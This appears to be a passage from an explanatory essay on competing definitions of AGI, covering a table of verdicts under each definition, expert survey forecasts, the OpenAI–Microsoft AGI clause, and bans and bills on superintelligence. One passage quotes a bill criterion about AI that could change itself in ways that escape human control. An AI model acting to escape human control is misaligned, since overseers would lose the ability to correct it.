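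| Definition or test | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, since 2023 | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | None, by their standard |
| Genewein and colleagues: the median adult on most cognitive tasks | Probably yes, since "most" allows for weak spots such as memory | Results for ordinary adults on a broad set of the same tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, at Competent | Unclear | Percentiles among skilled adults on a broad set of tasks |
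| Goertzel's 2007 book | Arguable; the systems can learn unfamiliar games | An agreed test of self-understanding |
| ARC Prize | Not shown, despite full marks on the adapted setup | Tests of learning where rules and goals are open-ended |
| OpenAI's charter | Not on current evidence; the best Remote Labor Index score is 41.3% | Results on a broad sample of paid work, including GDPval for Astra |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Undecided | The judges' rulings |
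| Legg's minimal AGI | Not shown | A search lasting months for ordinary tasks that the system fails |
| Burnell and colleagues | Unknown | A profile of all ten faculties against a representative human sample |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No for GPT-5, at 57%; probably still no, because notes don't count as memory | A score for a model from late 2026 |
| Top human-Expert Dominating AI | No; freelancers still do better work on most projects | None needed for a "no" |

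## What depends on which definition is used?

The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. It also affects which machines a ban would cover, and for nearly seven years it helped determine when some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end.

### Forecasts

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Some forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

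The 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2116. Earlier rounds of the survey found similar gaps.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
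| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The chance of automating all occupations by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of automating all tasks, but in these answers it is lower.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

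The first difference, over whether science might be disrupted, can't explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. Adamczewski (2024) reports the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and they show that the gap doesn't come from the statistics used to combine them. Asked for the chance within 20 years, the median respondent said 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. If fear of disruption explained the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of 20 years without disruption at only about 7% (2 ÷ 30).

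In a preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. That explanation fits poorly with the survey's other answers, because the jobs respondents most often expected to be automated last were in computing and mathematics, followed by science. Thinking about particular jobs seems a likelier explanation, because obstacles to replacing a surgeon are easier to think of than obstacles to replacing "every task".

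Even when the definition was the same, the answers depended on how the question was asked. People who gave a year for each probability put the 50% point for tasks 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations, combines them by a different method, and gets a median of 2073. He also finds that the forecast for tasks, which is the earlier one, has been reported far more widely. Pooling discourages people from quoting whichever date they prefer, but 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers and may not be what any respondent believed.

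All these figures reflect what researchers thought in 2023, and some are already out of date. The respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years later. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists those results only as "coming soon".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a different panel made in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100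 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records.

The 2050 date assumes that agreement comes this century, and there is a 20% chance that it does not. When that chance is included, the probability of agreement by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The experts put the probability of agreement before 2065 at 75% if it comes this century, so a rough interpolation moves the overall 50% point to about 2057.

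This definition is easier to meet than the 2023 survey's standard for tasks, because it excludes physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person, but the forecast is later. The panels were different, and the institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after someone builds it. A footnote also words the threshold differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher threshold than the 90th percentile, which 100,000 people meet or exceed in an occupation with a million members.

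*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, lists eight definitions that forecasters use, ranging from doing most economically valuable work to causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The review also separates three events: a system with the ability exists, people use it widely, and society changes measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, although software spreads faster than electrical wiring did.

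The review shows how easily definitions get mixed up. In one passage, it describes the 2023 survey's question about tasks as covering machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, but that wording comes from an older survey and sets a far lower bar. It also treats full automation of labour as requiring deployment, although respondents to the 2023 survey were told to ignore adoption. The review does not attribute every disagreement to definitions, and reports that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing.

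Some forecasts of AGI don't define it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". The report's publisher scores its own predictions each autumn, and counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Nobody can score "AGI 2027" without choosing a definition. Under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, AGI already existed when the publisher made the prediction, while under Hendrycks and colleagues' it might still not exist in 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Lee compares with the report, instead predicts when AI will be able to take over the coding at an AI company, which is a narrower event but one that people could tell had happened.

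### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, so the contract needed a definition. The text became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract's definition was almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter.

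This meant that OpenAI would gain if AGI arrived early and Microsoft would gain if it arrived late, while the definition didn't settle what counted as "most economically valuable work".

A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI by a profit figure instead. In December 2024, the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The agreement was not public, so this description relies on The Information's account.

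The profit test is a poor definition of intelligence because competition among companies with equally capable systems could push prices so low that none of them earned $100 billion. It makes more sense as a contract term, because OpenAI couldn't end Microsoft's rights until it had the means to pay its investors in full. The test also made an early end to those rights unlikely. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit before 2029. The wording still left some room for dispute, since judging an "ability to generate" profits requires predicting future sales.

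On 28 October 2025 the companies changed their terms so that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't give the definition the panel would use. A joint statement in February 2026 said that the definition and the process remained the same, but the passage that Willison quotes doesn't explain either.

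The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. The announcement by OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention AGI.

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
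| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Limited until AGI | Allowed for all products |

Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the phrase about technology progress as ending the AGI clause. The full contract isn't public, but that is the natural reading, at least for the payments, where fixed dates have replaced the definition. The October terms had already let Microsoft keep its licence after AGI, so each revision left less money dependent on a word that the companies might have had to fight over in court.

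### Bans and bills

A campaign or law to restrict AI has to specify what it would restrict, so choosing a date can't replace a definition. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

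This definition sets a high bar, close to Bostrom's but clearer about which humans a machine must outperform. It excludes AlphaFold, which has only one skill, and every general system of late 2026. It also excludes a machine that exactly equals the best specialist in every field, even though a million copies of it might be as dangerous as anything the signatories fear. The high bar helps politically, because people who want better AI tools can sign without opposing the systems they already use.

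The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses "artificial superintelligence" for something much weaker. A system qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals.
2. It can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially change itself in ways that escape human control.

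The second condition is roughly Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI, and the best systems of late 2026 probably meet it. Whether those systems are superintelligent under the bill therefore depends on how long they can work alone and whether they might escape control. A senator and a signatory of the Statement could both want to prevent superintelligence but disagree about whether it already exists.

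Another difficulty with bans on development is that they must apply before anyone can test the finished system. One solution is to regulate the computing power used in training. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's main requirement, government testing, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they are superintelligent. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above a much lower limit, 10^24 operations. That limit would have allowed GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 operations, but not GPT-4, which used an estimated 2 × 10^25.

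*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls such thresholds attractive because regulators can observe computing power more easily than ability, but crude because the same amount of computing power can produce very different systems. The thresholds also go out of date as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a run of 10^24 operations three years from now will achieve what a run of 2.7 × 10^25 achieves today. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

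Another approach is to regulate particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The RAND review points out that a system could have such an ability before it met any definition of AGI, and several AI companies base their safety rules on specific abilities for this reason. The definition of AGI still affects what officials think they are preparing for. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

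### Dropping the terms

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, avoided the term "AGI" but kept "superintelligence" for AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a reasonable choice for a paper about national security, because a system far ahead of everyone at nearly everything would meet most definitions, while people argue about systems near the human level. Hendrycks evidently still thought "AGI" could be usefully defined, since he co-wrote "A Definition of AGI", which appeared seven months later.

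Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he described in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and able to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This description is more specific and far more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and it may overlap with Genewein and colleagues' ASI.

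Other critics object that no definition could be neutral. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that deciding what counts as intelligence, and which abilities matter, is partly a judgement about values, and that calling AGI a purely technical goal hides this. For example, two of the definitions in use rest on choices that are defensible but don't follow from facts about intelligence. OpenAI's charter counts work according to what people pay for it, which leaves out looking after one's own parents but includes looking after someone else's for a wage. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics as much weight as on-the-spot reasoning.

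Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has defended the term AGI by arguing that a vague destination still gives a clear direction until one gets close to it. Someone driving from London to Scotland can head north before deciding which town to visit. In 2019, nearly any improvement in an AI system's breadth or skill brought it closer to AGI under every definition in this debate, so a researcher could work towards AGI without choosing a definition.

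Irving's reply is convincing for research in 2019 but less so for the systems of late 2026, which meet some definitions and fail others. A company trying to meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would now work on long-term memory that doesn't rely on notes, while one trying to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter might do better to let the model keep its notes and train it on more kinds of paid work. The reply also doesn't help with a contract or a ban, where people have to know whether such a system exists yet as well as which direction of research leads to it.

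### Do definitions move to suit their users?

Hanna and Bender argue that AGI is a myth that helps executives collect investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They say its promises helped to justify both OpenAI's huge data-centre project, Stargate, and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to hide.

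The Microsoft contract is their best evidence. Its reported profit threshold matched what investors were owed, and nobody could have arrived at that figure by studying intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also favoured a demanding economic test. METR lists world economic growth of 10% a year among the proposed definitions and traces it to his remarks in February 2025. At that rate the world economy would double in just over seven years. Microsoft still stood to lose rights when AGI arrived, so saying that AGI was a long way off suited the company. Nadella may have believed it anyway, since growth is a sensible measure for a businessman to use.

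The accusation fits OpenAI's behaviour less well. Its executives announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, five months after the company agreed to keep paying Microsoft regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Before that April agreement, a verified declaration of AGI could have ended the payments. The contract therefore gave OpenAI no reason to make the announcement when it did, but the launch of a new model did.

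Self-interest explains even less about the survey. The researchers who wrote its questions gained nothing from the gap, which they reported as a puzzle and which had exceeded sixty years in every round since 2016. Self-interest may have had more to do with what happened next, because a forecast of 2047 makes a better headline than one of 2116. People other than promoters also choose convenient definitions. The Statement is easier to sign because its definition is so demanding, and the senators' looser definition makes an alarming word come closer to describing systems that companies already sell.

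The accusation is therefore right about some definitions, but it does not explain in general why they differ. It is also easier to test than Hanna and Bender's remarks about motive suggest, because one can check whether a definition changed after the financial incentives did. A definition is harder to change to suit one side when people with opposing interests agree on it in advance. Marcus and Brundage did this in 2024, when they bet on opposite sides of the same ten tasks and let a panel decide the outcome.
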